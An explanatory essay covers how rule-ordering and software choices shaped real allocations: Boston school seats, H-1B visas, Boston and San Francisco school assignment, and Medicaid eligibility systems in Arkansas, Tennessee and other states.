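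Pathak and Sönmez, two of the economists behind the re-run, explained the problem to the mayor's advisory committee in January 2013. School officials immediately recommended a compromise order, which fills half of the walk-zone seats, then all the open seats, then the remaining walk-zone seats. In the ten-seat example, this admits six local children if the school fills three of its five walk-zone seats first, or seven if it fills two first. In the K1 data, it would have put 50.7% of applicants in walk-zone schools, about halfway between the figures for the two simpler orders.

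The discovery gave each side new arguments. Supporters of neighbourhood schools said that the error had shut hundreds of children out of local schools and that only changing the order for filling seats would honour the 1999 policy. The Metropolitan Area Planning Council, which supported wider choice, fought to keep the existing order, arguing that any extra advantage for local children would disproportionately harm Black and Hispanic students, who relied more on schools outside their walk zones. Other supporters of choice wanted to abolish walk-zone priority because it gave the false impression of helping local children.

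Sönmez suspects that some people on the choice side wanted to keep the 50-50 split because it looked like a concession but required them to give up almost nothing. However, he took part in the dispute, and the council's concern about unequal access is enough to explain its position.

Timing also made it harder to correct the problem by simply filling open seats first. By January 2013 the advisory committee was moving towards a new plan that would give each family a list of schools based on its home address. The plan already favoured nearby schools, so changing the order as well could have given local children a much larger advantage than anyone had agreed to. The committee recommended adopting the plan, keeping the old order for now and studying the issue further.

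Pathak and Sönmez then told the School Committee that the city had so far misled parents by accident, but would be misleading them deliberately if it kept the old order. Superintendent Carol Johnson rejected the advisory committee's recommendation on this point and proposed ending walk-zone priority, so that the new plan would work "in an honest and transparent way from the very beginning". The Jamaica Plain Gazette reported that the School Committee approved the new plan without walk-zone priority by six votes to one on 13 March 2013, starting in the 2014–15 school year. The change did not cover grade 9, which still had both the 50-50 split and the old order when Dur and colleagues wrote in April 2013.

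Both sides had spent years arguing over a walk-zone priority that had almost no effect. Abolishing it brought the stated rules into line with how places were actually assigned, but it did not give local children the advantage they were supposed to have under the 1999 policy.

### A mistake or a choice nobody noticed

Dur and colleagues think it is clear that Boston did not intend to undermine its own policy, and the evidence supports them. The 1999 document presents walk-zone priority as a real benefit to families who want a local school, and school officials proposed a new order for filling seats as soon as they learned what the old one did.

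But the software did not break any written rule. The policy document made half of the seats subject to walk-zone preference and left the rest "open to students outside of the walk zone". It did not specify which kind of seat a local child should take if they qualified for both. A programmer could even have read it as giving each group half of the seats, which is roughly what happened at popular schools. The software could not run without an order for filling the seats, so the software team chose one, and nobody recognised the choice as a policy decision.

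Other institutions have made this decision openly. At many publicly funded engineering colleges in India, applicants from disadvantaged castes who qualify without special treatment take regular seats, which leaves the reserved seats for those who need them. When India's Supreme Court considered the issue in 1975, a judge warned that the better-off members of disadvantaged groups could take all the benefits of reservation.

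Most people find the effect hard to see. In *Reversing Reserves*, Pathak, Rees-Jones and Sonmez (2020) asked 1,013 Americans to choose between systems of this kind. About 40% made choices consistent with believing the order was irrelevant, and hardly anyone showed full understanding. Boston's parents and officials were therefore unlikely to spot the problem from a description of the rules.

Boston's assignments alone would suggest that the city gave almost no weight to whether students lived near a school. As with PROGRESA's poverty score, this implied objective describes what the system did rather than what officials wanted.

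The mistake also helped some children from outside the walk zones, who won seats that the 1999 compromise would probably have given to local children. In Pathak and Shi's simulations, increasing the walk-zone share generally shortened journeys, but it reduced access to schools with high test results for the children who had the least access to them. The accidental order therefore helped families without a suitable school nearby, which was one part of the 1999 aim, at the expense of the other part. The research does not settle how a city should balance the two.

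### The same problem in a visa lottery

The order of filling places has also affected the H-1B visa, which lets American employers hire skilled foreign workers temporarily. Under a 2004 law, the government makes 65,000 visas a year available to all qualified applicants and reserves another 20,000 for people with an advanced degree from an American institution. The law does not specify which group to allocate first.

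Pathak and colleagues compared the four procedures that the immigration agency used between fiscal years 2005 and 2020. They calculated how many visas advanced-degree holders would get under each one, assuming the average yearly numbers of applicants for 2013 to 2017, which were 137,017 general applicants and 55,900 advanced-degree holders.

| Fiscal years | Visas allocated first | Ranking of applicants | Visas for advanced-degree holders |
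|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | General | One, by arrival date | 38,834 |
| 2006–2008 | Reserved | One, by arrival date | 24,630 |
| 2009–2019 | Reserved | Two separate lotteries | 33,495 |
| From 2020 | General | Two separate lotteries | 38,834 |

In this calculation, advanced-degree holders are 29% of applicants. Under the 2006–2008 procedure they get 29% of the 85,000 visas, the same share they would expect with no reserved visas. As in Boston, a reserve that looked generous had no effect because applicants at the front of the queue filled it.

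Only the 2020 change was meant to favour advanced-degree holders, and it had the smallest effect of the three, at about 5,300 visas. The 2006 change reduced their visas by about 14,200, and the 2009 change restored about 8,900. Both seem to have happened for administrative reasons. The 2004 law took effect after the agency had allocated the general visas for fiscal year 2005, so that year's order was unavoidable. The agency later introduced the two lotteries because employers were rushing to file first, and more than 150,000 petitions had arrived on a single day.

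These figures isolate the effect of the rules and are not counts of visas issued in those years. The actual share of those selected who had advanced degrees rose from 56% to 63% after the 2020 change, according to the immigration law firm BAL, although it had already been rising.

On 27 February 2026, the government replaced the equal-chance lottery with one that gives better-paid applicants a higher chance of selection, as the law firm Faegre Drinker explains. Applicants now get one to four entries depending on their wage level, and those with an American advanced degree still get an additional chance, according to Tonkon Torp's *DHS Finalizes H-1B Weighted Selection Rule with No Changes*. The 65,000 and 20,000 limits remain, so the number of visas that go to advanced-degree holders still depends partly on which limit the agency fills first.

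## Boston and San Francisco: equal access and diversity under school choice

In March 2013, Boston dropped walk-zone priority and promised families "good schools, close to home" under a new plan. San Francisco had started a new citywide choice system in 2011, with racial integration as its first aim. In both cities, most children got a school their family had ranked near the top. But access to good schools remained unequal in Boston, and San Francisco's schools remained segregated.

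### How Boston built each child's list

Under Boston's old plan, families could choose any school in their zone or within a mile of home. *Evaluation of Boston Public Schools' Home-Based Assignment Plan* (O'Brien and Hill, 2020) reports that people wanted fairer access to good schools, more places near home and shorter journeys. The new plan replaced the zones with a list of schools for each home address, starting with kindergarten and grade 6 in 2014–15.

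The school system sorted schools into four tiers, using the level of pupils' state test scores and how much the scores had grown. Tier 1 was the best. O’Brien, Hill and Contreras (2018), in *An Evaluation of Equity in the Boston Public Schools’ Home-Based Assignment Policy*, explain that each list contained:

- the two closest Tier 1 schools
- the four closest schools in Tiers 1 and 2
- the six closest schools in Tiers 1, 2 and 3
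- every school within a mile of home
- citywide schools, any school a sibling attended, and some special programmes.

The table applies the first four rules to an invented child with nine schools in the area.

| School | Miles from home | Tier | Why it is on the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.3 | 3 | Within a mile |
| B | 0.5 | 4 | Within a mile |
| C | 0.8 | 2 | Within a mile |
| D | 1.2 | 4 | Not on the list |
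| E | 1.3 | 3 | Six closest in Tiers 1–3 |
| F | 1.5 | 2 | Four closest in Tiers 1–2 |
| G | 1.9 | 1 | Two closest in Tier 1 |
| H | 2.1 | 3 | Six closest in Tiers 1–3 |
| I | 2.8 | 1 | Two closest in Tier 1 |

This child can choose from two Tier 1 schools, but both are nearly two miles away or farther. The operational rule sets a minimum number of good schools but does not limit how far away they can be or guarantee any particular chance of a seat.

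### A good school on the list and a seat in it

O'Brien and colleagues, who worked with the Boston Area Research Initiative at Northeastern and Harvard universities, used school records from three years before the change and three years after it. To study the lists of schools offered to families, they worked out which schools the same children could have chosen under the old zones. They could not do this for seat assignments, because nobody knows how those families would have ranked the old options, so they compared actual assignments before and after the change. This is weaker evidence because other things may have changed too.

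The average kindergarten list shrank from 30 schools to 15, and the number of Tier 1 schools on it fell from 6.5 to 2.5. This did not necessarily lower a child's chances, since each school also appeared on far fewer lists. To allow for competition, the evaluators calculated a "seat share" for each child:

Sᵢ = Σⱼ (seats in school j ÷ number of lists that include school j)

The sum covers the schools on child i's list, or only those in a particular tier. Suppose two children each have two Tier 1 schools on their lists, and every school has 50 seats. If the first child's schools are each on 250 lists and the second child's are each on 1,000, their seat shares are 0.4 and 0.1, but the plan treats the two children as having equal access.

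The next table gives the results for kindergarten under the new plan.

| | Black | Latino | White | Asian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tier 1 seat share | 0.19 | 0.31 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Attended a Tier 1 school | 12% | 18% | 44% | 43% |
| Attended a Tier 4 school | 37% | 24% | 10% | 10% |
| Got their first choice | 70% | 74% | 81% | 82% |

Black children had about 80% as many Tier 1 schools on their lists as White children (2.39 compared with 2.98), but less than half the seat share. Many lived in Roxbury, Dorchester and Mattapan, which have few Tier 1 schools and a lot of children. In Charlestown, the Tier 1 seat share was 1.15, or more than one seat per child. Seat share is a crude measure because it assumes every family wants every school on its list, but actual enrolment followed a similar pattern.

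Some of the gap came from when families applied. Boston fills seats in several rounds, and the most popular schools fill up early. The first round included 64% of Black kindergarteners and 85% of White ones. O'Brien and colleagues estimate that 74% of Black children would have got their first choice if application timing were the only factor. The actual figure was 70%, so competition for seats probably contributed too.

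The plan did not create these inequalities. Among kindergarteners, no group's share in any tier changed by more than five percentage points after the plan began.

In grade 6, however, the school system did not apply its own rule correctly. It built the lists from the closest good schools that had a kindergarten, then removed any that did not teach grade 6. More than half of the grade 6 pupils in Jamaica Plain and Roslindale, and over a third in Roxbury, had no Tier 1 school on their lists, although the policy entitled them to two. The evaluators considered this foreseeable and easy to fix. The share of Black grade 6 pupils in Tier 4 schools rose from 13% to 22%, but the share of all grade 6 pupils in those schools also rose, from 7% to 13%, so the faulty lists may explain only part of the increase.

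O'Brien and colleagues recommended that Boston base its guarantee on competition for seats instead of the number of schools. This would make the lists fairer but would not add a good school in Mattapan. O'Brien said in Northeastern University's *Here's what happened when Boston tried to assign students good schools* that without good schools throughout the city, "you can't offer equal access to quality".

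### Shorter journeys and slightly less mixing

The plan brought children closer to their schools. The average distance for kindergarteners fell from 1.4 miles to 1.15, or about 18%, less than half the 40% reduction the city was expecting, according to the Jamaica Plain Gazette. Most of the gain came from cutting the longest journeys. For grade 6 pupils, who have fewer schools to choose from, the average fell from 1.8 miles to 1.7. Mattapan kindergarteners who got into a Tier 1 school travelled over 2.5 miles on average, compared with about one mile for Tier 1 kindergarteners citywide.

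Some supporters had also hoped that children from the same streets would go to school together, but the average neighbourhood still sent its kindergarteners to 10 schools, down from 11. Each list started from a single address, so children at opposite ends of a neighbourhood could have different Tier 1 schools.

The lists made kindergartens slightly more segregated. About 74% of Boston's pupils were Black or Latino, but the average Black or Latino kindergartener attended a school where 81% of pupils were. This gap of seven percentage points was up from five under the old zones. One would expect a small increase when children in a segregated city travel less far to school.

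### San Francisco's priority for low-scoring areas

San Francisco put fewer limits on choice, and families could rank as many of the 72 elementary schools as they liked. *Modeling Assumptions Clash with the Real World* (Robertson, Nguyen and Salehi, 2021) reports that the first aim in the city's policy was to "reverse the trend of racial isolation", and that the policy also promised fair access to opportunities and an open process.

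When a school had too many applicants, the district gave priority to siblings, then to children from the 20% of census tracts with the lowest test scores, then to children from the school's own attendance area (Allman, Ashlagi and colleagues, 2022, *Designing School Choice for Diversity in the San Francisco Unified School District*). A lottery broke ties. *Rank-heterogeneous Preference Models for School Choice* (2023) also lists a priority, just below siblings, for some local children already in pre-kindergarten.

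The priority for low-scoring areas was the main tool for integration. Legal restrictions kept the district from using a child's own race or background, so it used the child's address as a proxy. In 2017, 53% of Black applicants lived in a qualifying area, so nearly half got no help from the priority. Some well-off newcomers to gentrifying areas qualified, although the priority was not meant for them.

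The priority was very effective at getting families their first choice, which 96% of children who had it received in 2017, compared with 58% of other children. Children with the priority enrolled in schools where an average of 45% of third graders met the state's English standard, compared with about 32% at schools in their own neighbourhoods and 57% at the schools other children attended. The priority and citywide choice together therefore seem to have narrowed the gap but not closed it.

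The district was still missing its first aim. In December 2018 the Board of Education found that segregation had increased since the system began, and voted to replace it. The San Francisco Public Press had already reported that most families were getting their first choice while classroom diversity suffered.

### Why satisfied families can mean segregated schools

An invented example shows how both can be true. Two schools, North and South, have ten seats each, and ten children live near each school. In each area, eight families rank the local school first and two rank the other school first. Deferred acceptance gives all 20 children their first choice, and each school takes eight children from its own area. Giving southern children priority at both schools changes nothing, because neither school turns anyone away. To mix the schools evenly, the district would have to deny six families their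 first choice.

A matching algorithm assigns students using the rankings that families submit, so divisions in those rankings carry over into the schools. *What If I Don't Like Any Of The Choices?* (2020) attributes San Francisco's failure on diversity largely to racial and economic segregation in families' preferences. Those preferences can reflect what families know about the schools and how far they can travel, as well as what they like.

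Robertson and colleagues interviewed 13 parents, read 12 online discussions and analysed 4,594 kindergarten applications from 2017. One parent compared touring schools to a full-time job. None of the 13 felt they clearly understood the algorithm. Another parent, who had a child with special needs and no car, explained why a school three blocks uphill was impractical. An advisory council of Black parents had also raised concerns about racism in racially mixed classrooms, which could give a family good reason to rank a less diverse school first. The researchers acknowledge that the interviews under-represent poor, Black and Hispanic families. The interviews are therefore better evidence of how hard the system was to use than of why those families chose as they did.

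The applications cover a much wider group. Families with the low-scoring-area priority ranked 5.5 schools on average, compared with 11.6 for other families and 16.5 for White families. Families with short lists may have had less time or information, or they may have expected to get their first choice. Among families with the priority, 96% got theirs.

Some parents tried to improve their chances by listing only two schools or as many as possible. Robertson and colleagues treat this as conflicting with the theory, because they describe the algorithm as strategy-proof. But from 2010 to 2018, San Francisco used a modified form of Top Trading Cycles, an algorithm in which families in effect swap their priorities at different schools. Allman and colleagues found that this version was not strategy-proof, so parents who suspected that tactics could help may have been right until the district switched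 to deferred acceptance in 2019.

### What parents' rankings reward

Supporters of school choice often argue that competition for applicants makes schools better. That argument depends on families ranking schools by how much their children would learn there (the school's treatment effect).

Abdulkadiroğlu, Pathak and colleagues tested this in *Do Parents Value School Effectiveness?* (2017) by comparing how New York City families ranked high schools with estimates of each school's effect on test scores, graduation and college attendance. Parents preferred schools with high-achieving pupils, and those schools tended to improve results more. But among schools with similar pupils, the rankings were unrelated to effectiveness. A school that taught better without attracting stronger pupils would therefore not become more popular.

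The study covers teenagers in another city, and parents of kindergarteners may choose differently, but its findings are consistent with what San Francisco parents told Robertson and colleagues. These parents relied on other parents' opinions and on published test scores, which correlate closely with the income and race of a school's pupils. The district said the system had created "unhealthy competition", with enrolment ranging from about 100 pupils at some schools to nearly 700 at others.

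Boston's tiers have a milder version of the same problem. They are based on growth in test scores, which comes closer to measuring a school's effectiveness, but also on the level of scores, which depends heavily on which students enrol.

### Simulating a replacement

Allman and colleagues worked with San Francisco to design a new system. They first used rankings from 2014 to 2018 to estimate how families choose. Their model has the same form as the one fitted to PROGRESA's ranking of households, but it uses a programme's appeal to a family instead of the gain in social welfare. In the model, appeal depends on distance, language, siblings and the school itself. They estimated that the odds of a family preferring a school in its own attendance area to an otherwise identical school outside it were about 2.5 to 1.

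The team then used a computer to divide the city into zones, predicted how families would rank the schools in their zone, and ran deferred acceptance on the predicted rankings. Zones of six to eight schools worked best. Zones of four to six schools were too small to offset the segregation of the surrounding neighbourhoods, and in zones of nine to eleven schools, families' choices separated the children again.

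The table compares the actual 2018–19 assignment with three simulated policies. Here a "high-poverty school" is one where the share of pupils eligible for free or reduced-price lunches is more than 15% above the district average. The reserves hold seats for children from different kinds of neighbourhood. The policy in the last column keeps citywide choice but gives priority to children from a larger group of disadvantaged areas.

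| | Actual | Zones | Zones with reserves | Citywide, new priorities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black, Latino and Pacific Islander children in high-poverty schools | 29% | 24% | 11% | 11% |
| Black children in high-poverty schools | 26% | 16% | 20% | 9% |
| Latino children in high-poverty schools | 29% | 26% | 9% | 11% |
| Average distance to school (miles) | 1.39 | 1.35 | 1.29 | 1.91 |
| Children who got one of their top three choices | 80% | 64% | 59% | 74% |

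Zones with reserves achieve the diversity aim on average, but almost all of the benefit from adding the reserves goes to Latino children. Black children are slightly more likely to attend a high-poverty school than under zones alone. Their chance of getting a top-three choice falls from 94% under the actual system to 57%, the largest drop of any group compared. A district would see these differences only if it tracked each group separately.

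In the simulations, families' preferences stay the same and nobody leaves because of the new rules. About 20% of families who apply already choose not to enrol. If better-off families left in greater numbers after losing their preferred schools, the real gain in diversity would be smaller.

In December 2020 the board approved zones with reserves. It had named diversity, predictability and proximity as its goals, with diversity the most important, and had not included choice.

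### From zones to neighbourhood schools

San Francisco never put the zones into use. The plan was originally due to start in 2024–25. The school district postponed the start to 2026–27 because the zone maps were so complex to draw (SFUSD, *Extending Student Assignment Policy Timeline by One Year to 2026-27*, 2022). It then cancelled that start, citing "district circumstances", and kept citywide choice (SFUSD, *April 2025 Update*, 2025).

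On 13 October 2026 the board voted 5–2 to develop a system based on neighbourhood schools, although parents had shown more support for an option that kept more choice (Maxwell, 2026, *SF School Board Approves New Neighborhood Enrollment Plan Limiting School Choice*). The new system would guarantee each child a neighbourhood elementary school from autumn 2028 (Boehm, 2026, *SFUSD board backs neighborhood schools, ending elementary school lottery*). The lottery has not ended yet. A final vote is planned for 13 April 2027, and staff still have to draw the attendance areas (SFUSD, 2026). Many families doubt that the replacement will work (Boehm, 2026, *S.F. parents hate the school enrollment lottery*).

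The new plan may make school assignments more predictable, but it is unlikely to increase diversity much. Allman and colleagues had simulated a similar plan that automatically gave children a place at their neighbourhood school and let them apply elsewhere. They dropped it because it made schools no more diverse than the existing system did. Their research was published on 2 November 2026, three weeks after the vote. Roth (2026), in *School choice in San Francisco*, quotes its conclusion that several policies could reduce segregation but none was better than the others on every goal.

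San Francisco also plans to invest in every neighbourhood's schools, starting with the most underserved. This would address the problem that Boston's evaluators thought no assignment system could solve.

### Hitzig's "normative gap"

In *The Normative Gap* (2020), the economist Zoë Hitzig argues that mechanism design, the theory behind these algorithms, has replaced school districts' own ideals of justice. Mechanism design studies how to build rules that produce good results when people act on their own preferences. A district may want integration or equal opportunity, but mechanism designers offer properties they can prove, such as strategy-proofness and efficiency. As Robertson and colleagues summarise the argument, matching theory assumes that the ideal outcome gives every child their first choice. Economists often present this as objectively best, but it is only one of many ways to distribute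 school places.

The market designers reply that the algorithm leaves these decisions to the district, which sets the priorities, the reserves and the limits on choice. Allman and colleagues describe choosing among the trade-offs as a "value decision" for policymakers. Their work supports this reply, since they showed the board the downsides of each option and the board chose diversity over choice.

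The reply is weaker as an account of what happened before 2018. San Francisco already had a priority meant to promote integration, and 96% of the children who held it got their first choice. By the algorithm's standard this was close to perfect, so the priority could do little more for them. A priority helps a child only at the schools the family has ranked. A district that wants integration therefore has to know in advance how families will choose, and may have to overrule some of their choices.

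Some aims cannot be written as a priority. Robertson and colleagues give the example of a district that wants to provide good schools in the neighbourhoods where underserved children live, instead of helping some of those children to leave. The district would need to move money and teachers, which an algorithm that only assigns pupils to schools cannot do.

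## US Medicaid: when software applies a different rule from the law

American courts and federal officials have repeatedly found software that contradicts the rules of Medicaid, the public health insurance for people with low incomes. Those rules are far more detailed than Boston's policy, which did not specify an order for filling seats, so the city's software broke no written rule. Medicaid covered 86.2 million people in February 2023, according to *Medicaid Eligibility* (2024), a report by GAO, Congress's audit agency. States run the programme under federal law, often with software that contractors build and maintain. The software helps to decide whether people still qualify, which states generally check every year, and how much care disabled people get at home. Medicaid is an entitlement, so a coding error can wrongly exclude people even when benefits don't have to be rationed.

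### Arkansas's home-care hours

Until 2016, nurses in Arkansas decided how many hours of home help older and disabled people needed with tasks such as dressing and bathing. That January the state merged two care programmes into one, called ARChoices. Federal officials approved it on the understanding that the state would set the hours with an objective tool, according to the Arkansas Department of Human Services' *Court Ordered Information*. The state already used an assessment called ArPath to decide who qualified. It now applied a method called Resource Utilization Groups to the answers, which sorts people into groups and gives each group a fixed number of hours.

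Under this method, a small change in one answer could move a person to a different group. Suppose a woman who scores 11 for help with daily tasks gets 37 hours a week, but would get 28 if she scored 10 (these figures are invented). If the assessor records that she needs "some" help with eating instead of "a lot", and this lowers her score by one point, she loses nine hours although her condition has not changed. A nurse who set the hours directly could have chosen a number in between, such as 35.

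About 4,000 of the 8,000 people on the programme faced cuts, according to *Medicaid Home-Based Care*, an account by a lawyer who represented some of them. People with conditions such as quadriplegia and multiple sclerosis lost 20% to 50% of their hours of care. Some got bed sores because nobody turned them, and others missed medical appointments or had to lie in their own waste. Around 100 people sought help from Legal Aid of Arkansas within a year, according to the organisation's *ARChoices*. Most had been getting at least 40 hours a week and had lost 20% to 60% of them.

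These figures come from the side that sued, and people who went to a lawyer had probably lost more than average. Some recipients gained hours, but Legal Aid noted that comparing the number of winners and losers could mislead if, for example, winners gained two hours a week on average and losers lost six. The state had not released data on who gained or lost most.

Testimony at a federal trial in 2016 exposed faulty rules in the software. Officials would have struggled to notice them. According to Legal Aid, the algorithm was 16 pages long, and a division director and senior staff at the department testified that they did not understand it.

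The main court rulings concerned procedure, not how many hours of care recipients needed. In October 2016 a federal judge found that the state had not given a 90-year-old recipient enough information about why it was cutting her hours (Arkansas Democrat-Gazette, *2nd suit filed over in-home care cuts*). The state then revised its notices. Seven recipients sued in state court in January 2017, and Judge Wendell Griffen temporarily reversed their cuts, but his order did not help the thousands of others who had lost hours (Arkansas Democrat-Gazette, *Advocates in Arkansas at odds over Medicaid suit*). In May 2018 Griffen ruled that the state had not given adequate public notice before adopting the algorithm, and banned its use until the state issued proper rules for it (Associated Press, 2018).

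Arkansas then asked whether it could award hours without the algorithm. A federal Medicaid official replied that the state could not let nurses use discretion, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *DHS told to apply disabled care tool*. Consistency is a reasonable aim, since two nurses might give the same person different hours, but a consistent formula can still give everyone with a particular condition too little care.

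The state later adopted a simpler system that still used algorithms. The recipients' lawyer writes in *Medicaid Home-Based Care* that the new system classed 30% of people on the programme as ineligible for any care, and that many lost their care before they could appeal. In 2023 the state agreed to pay $460,000 to settle a lawsuit by three disabled people, and to change its process to prevent improper cuts (Legal Aid of Arkansas' *Arkansas DHS agrees to pay $460,000 to settle case* (2023)). A disabled man has similarly sued Nebraska over its assessment algorithm, according to the National Health Law Program's *Nebraskan with Disabilities, Backed by Four Nonprofits, Sues State*.

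### How a parent's missing form cost children their cover

During the pandemic, Congress gave states extra money on condition that they kept people on Medicaid. In April 2023 states could start removing people again. They have since completed 89 million eligibility checks and removed about 27 million people, according to a later GAO report. Many of those people no longer qualified, but some states also removed people who still qualified.

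Federal law requires a state to try first to renew a person's cover from reliable records it already has, such as wage data. If the records are enough, the person does not have to do anything. The state must do this separately for each member of a household, because their income limits can differ. In most states the limit for adults is 133% of the federal poverty line or lower, while the median limit for children is 255%, according to *Requirements to Conduct Medicaid and CHIP Renewal at the Individual Level* (2023) from CMS, the federal agency that oversees Medicaid. CHIP is a related insurance programme for children.

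Many states' software checked the whole household instead. Let E be 1 if the state's records show that a person qualifies, and 0 if they do not. For person i in a household of n people, the two rules for automatic renewal are

law: renew i if Eᵢ = 1

software: renew i if E₁ × E₂ × … × Eₙ = 1

Suppose a mother and her two children have an income of 180% of the poverty line, in a state with Medicaid income limits of 133% for adults and 255% for children. The law requires the state to renew the children's cover immediately and lets it ask the mother for more information. The software instead sends one form for all three. If she does not return it, perhaps because she knows she earns too much to qualify, her children lose their cover too.

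The household rule is harder on larger families. If each of four people had an independent 80% chance of passing the check, the state would automatically renew 80% of them on average under the law, but only 41% (0.8⁴) under the software's rule. The real gap is smaller, because people in the same household share much of their income and tend to pass or fail together.

On 30 August 2023, CMS wrote to every state, telling those with the problem to stop removing affected people for missing paperwork, restore their cover from the date it ended and correct their systems. States that refused risked losing federal money. HFMA's *CMS pressures states to restore Medicaid coverage for some beneficiaries* reports that 29 states and Washington, D.C., had acknowledged the problem by 21 September. Nearly 500,000 people were due to regain cover, according to CMS's *Coverage for Half a Million Children and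 Families Will Be Reinstated* (2023).

That count was preliminary. GAO later reported that 29 states had broken the rule and that about 420,000 eligible people had temporarily lost cover in 28 of them. The remaining state corrected the problem before it removed anyone. Fifteen states each removed fewer than 5,000 people, and two each removed more than 50,000. By January 2024 the states had reinstated everyone in this group, according to CMS.

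Some states had misunderstood the law rather than made a coding error. Officials in Illinois told GAO they had not read federal guidance as requiring a separate check for each person, so the state's systems checked households. The director of the state Medicaid directors' association wrote that the issue had "not emerged previously" (McEvoy, in *NAMD responds to ex parte issue*). GAO described the requirement as long-standing and found that CMS had not previously detected the violations. The faulty rule could therefore have continued unnoticed for years if the 2023 renewals had not affected so many people at once.

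### The ruling on Tennessee's eligibility system

Court records from Tennessee show in more detail how such errors happen. In 2019, the state introduced a system that the consulting firm Deloitte had designed and built. It turns eligibility rules into an algorithm and can decide cases without human involvement. In August 2024, a judge in the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Tennessee ruled in *A.M.C. v. Smith* (2024) that the state had violated Medicaid law, disability law and the constitutional right to due process. The plaintiffs won at least partly on ten of the fifteen issues.

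People can qualify for Medicaid in Tennessee through dozens of categories, and the state must consider all of them before it ends someone's coverage. The court found that programming errors and design defects had prevented the state from doing so consistently. Those affected included people who became disabled before age 22 and later lost a federal disability payment because they began receiving Social Security benefits through a parent. For them, the state must ignore the Social Security income. Under another category, called Pickle, the state ignores only the cost-of-living increases since the person lost the disability payment.

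When the state moved Michael Hill's records to the new system, it put him in the Pickle category by mistake. If a man received $1,400 a month from Social Security, including $300 from cost-of-living increases, the correct category would count none of the $1,400. Pickle would count $1,100, which would disqualify him if the limit were $900. The system determined that Hill's income was too high for Pickle and failed to identify that he qualified through the other category. The state returned him to the correct category only in April 2020, almost a year after it first told him his cover would end.

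DiJuana Davis and her five children also lost cover. The old system had given their family the same case number as another family, so the new one merged the two and sent Davis's letters to the wrong address, then ended the cover when nobody replied. Davis could not have an operation that the state had already approved. The state could not tell which other families the system had sorted wrongly, and relied on them to appeal or apply again.

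The notices made errors harder to challenge. Every notice included the sentence "Before we made our decision we looked at you for different kinds of coverage," which the court found misleading. More than 179,000 people also received notices that cited a 95-page set of rules instead of the specific rule behind the decision. The official with the final say over the system's design admitted that federal law required a specific citation. The state kept the general citation for more than three years after it finished rewriting the rules, because it considered other changes to the system more urgent.

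The court sent the two sides to mediation over what the state would have to change, according to Selendy Gay (2024), a law firm that represented the plaintiffs.

### How errors get into the code

Citron's warning that programmers alter rules drew partly on Colorado, where the benefits system asked food aid applicants whether they were "beggars". The state had no legal reason to ask this. *Code-ifying the Law* (Escher, Bilik and colleagues, 2024) points out that no law or official guidance used the word.

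The way agencies divide the work makes such changes more likely. *Catala* describes how French agencies build legal software. Lawyers turn the statute into a detailed written specification, and programmers turn the specification into code, often without looking at the statute again. A programmer who works this way will copy the lawyers' mistakes and may have to guess what unclear parts of the specification mean.

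Escher and colleagues asked 15 teams to turn part of a bankruptcy law into a tool that would tell people which debts a court could cancel, and watched them do it. Nine teams had only computer scientists, and six paired a computer scientist with an upper-level law student. The law deals with debts from fraud, family support payments and student loans. Someone may have all three, so a correct tool has to assess each one separately.

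Only two of the 15 tools got the law's structure right, one from the nine computer science teams and one from the six mixed teams. Some tools stopped asking questions as soon as a user reported owing child support, so that person would never learn that a court might cancel their student loans. The states' household checks contained a similar logical error, letting the answer to one question settle others that the law keeps separate.

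The law students usually understood the statute but struggled to explain it to their partners. Many wrote outlines or flowcharts that left out people with several debts, and the programmers followed these outlines and flowcharts. In half of the mixed teams, the law student did not help test the tool. The one mixed team that succeeded kept returning to the meaning of the law, and its law student learned enough about the code to write the instructions in a form close to a programming language.

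Adding a law student also made some rules harsher. A court can cancel a student loan if repaying it would cause "undue hardship", which judges interpret case by case. Five of the six mixed teams replaced this with stricter tests that were easier to code. Many law students used the federal poverty line as a cutoff, although courts have cancelled the loans of people with incomes above it. Fifteen of the 19 computer scientists were willing to let court clerks use their tool to decide real cases, but none of the six law students were.

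This was a small experiment with students and recent graduates, who had at most five hours. Escher and colleagues caution against applying the results to large commercial projects with more time, money and testing, so the high error rate may not carry over to a company like Deloitte. But the experiment shows that a clear statute and a lawyer on the team are not enough to prevent mistakes, and the errors in Illinois and Tennessee show that large systems can have them too.

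### Testing a system from outside

An outsider can find errors of this kind without seeing the code. Escher and Banovic (2020), in *Exposing Error in Poverty Management Technology*, tested a Pennsylvania website that tells people whether they are likely to qualify for five benefits. They proceeded in four steps:

1. They used census data to create 68,983 realistic test households.
2. They wrote a program that entered each household's details into the website and recorded the answers.
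3. A researcher with degrees in law and computer science turned the official rules into separate code.
4. They compared the two sets of answers and looked for patterns in the differences.

The table shows how many test households qualified for three of the benefits. The ranges reflect stricter and looser versions of the rules, partly because the website did not ask for all the information the rules require.

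| Benefit | According to the website | According to the researchers' code | Example of an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subsidised child care | 0 | 3,198–4,641 | Rejected every household |
| Food aid | 21,071 | 21,568–26,945 | Counted schoolchildren's wages |
| Free or cheaper school meals | 4,230 | 3,310 | Accepted a family with $828,500 a year |

The error with food aid was easy to miss. The rules exclude the wages of a child who is 17 or younger, attends school and lives with a parent. In one test household, two parents together earned $39,000 and their 16-year-old son earned $5,000. The parents' earnings were below the $41,200 limit for a family of four, but the website rejected the family. When a researcher changed the son's income to zero, the website accepted them.

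The website also wrongly told grandparents raising grandchildren that they could not get cash assistance. For medical cover it leaned the other way, rejecting only 380 of the 68,983 households. Escher and Banovic argue that such a tool should favour finding people eligible, because filling in an unnecessary form harms people less than going without food or medical care.

The website only gives advice, so these numbers do not measure how many families lost benefits. Some rejected families may have applied anyway, while others may have given up without an official decision they could appeal. The method also works only for rules with clear answers, and only if the researchers coded those rules correctly.

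### Caseworkers make mistakes too

The Tennessee case partly supports the argument, made by supporters of automation, that caseworkers also make mistakes and that a programmer can correct a software error for everyone at once. One employee looked for a key piece of information in only one place and so wrongly told Patrick Guyton that his cover would end. Another employee ended a paralysed man's cover without telling him. Before the pandemic the state handled about 100,000 annual renewals and 200,000 other checks a month. The new system could often approve people overnight, while the old systems could not make automatic decisions.

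Software errors can wrongly keep people on Medicaid as well as remove them. GAO reports that a defect in California kept about 175,000 people enrolled who should have been removed. In Texas, system errors removed about 100,000 eligible people, including some who had returned their forms.

A software error usually affects far more people than a caseworker's mistake. If 100 caseworkers each handle 1,000 cases and five misread a rule, they may get up to 5,000 cases wrong. If a programmer misreads the same rule, all 100,000 are at risk. Colleagues may also notice when one caseworker's decisions differ from everyone else's, but a software error creates no such difference because the software repeats it every time.

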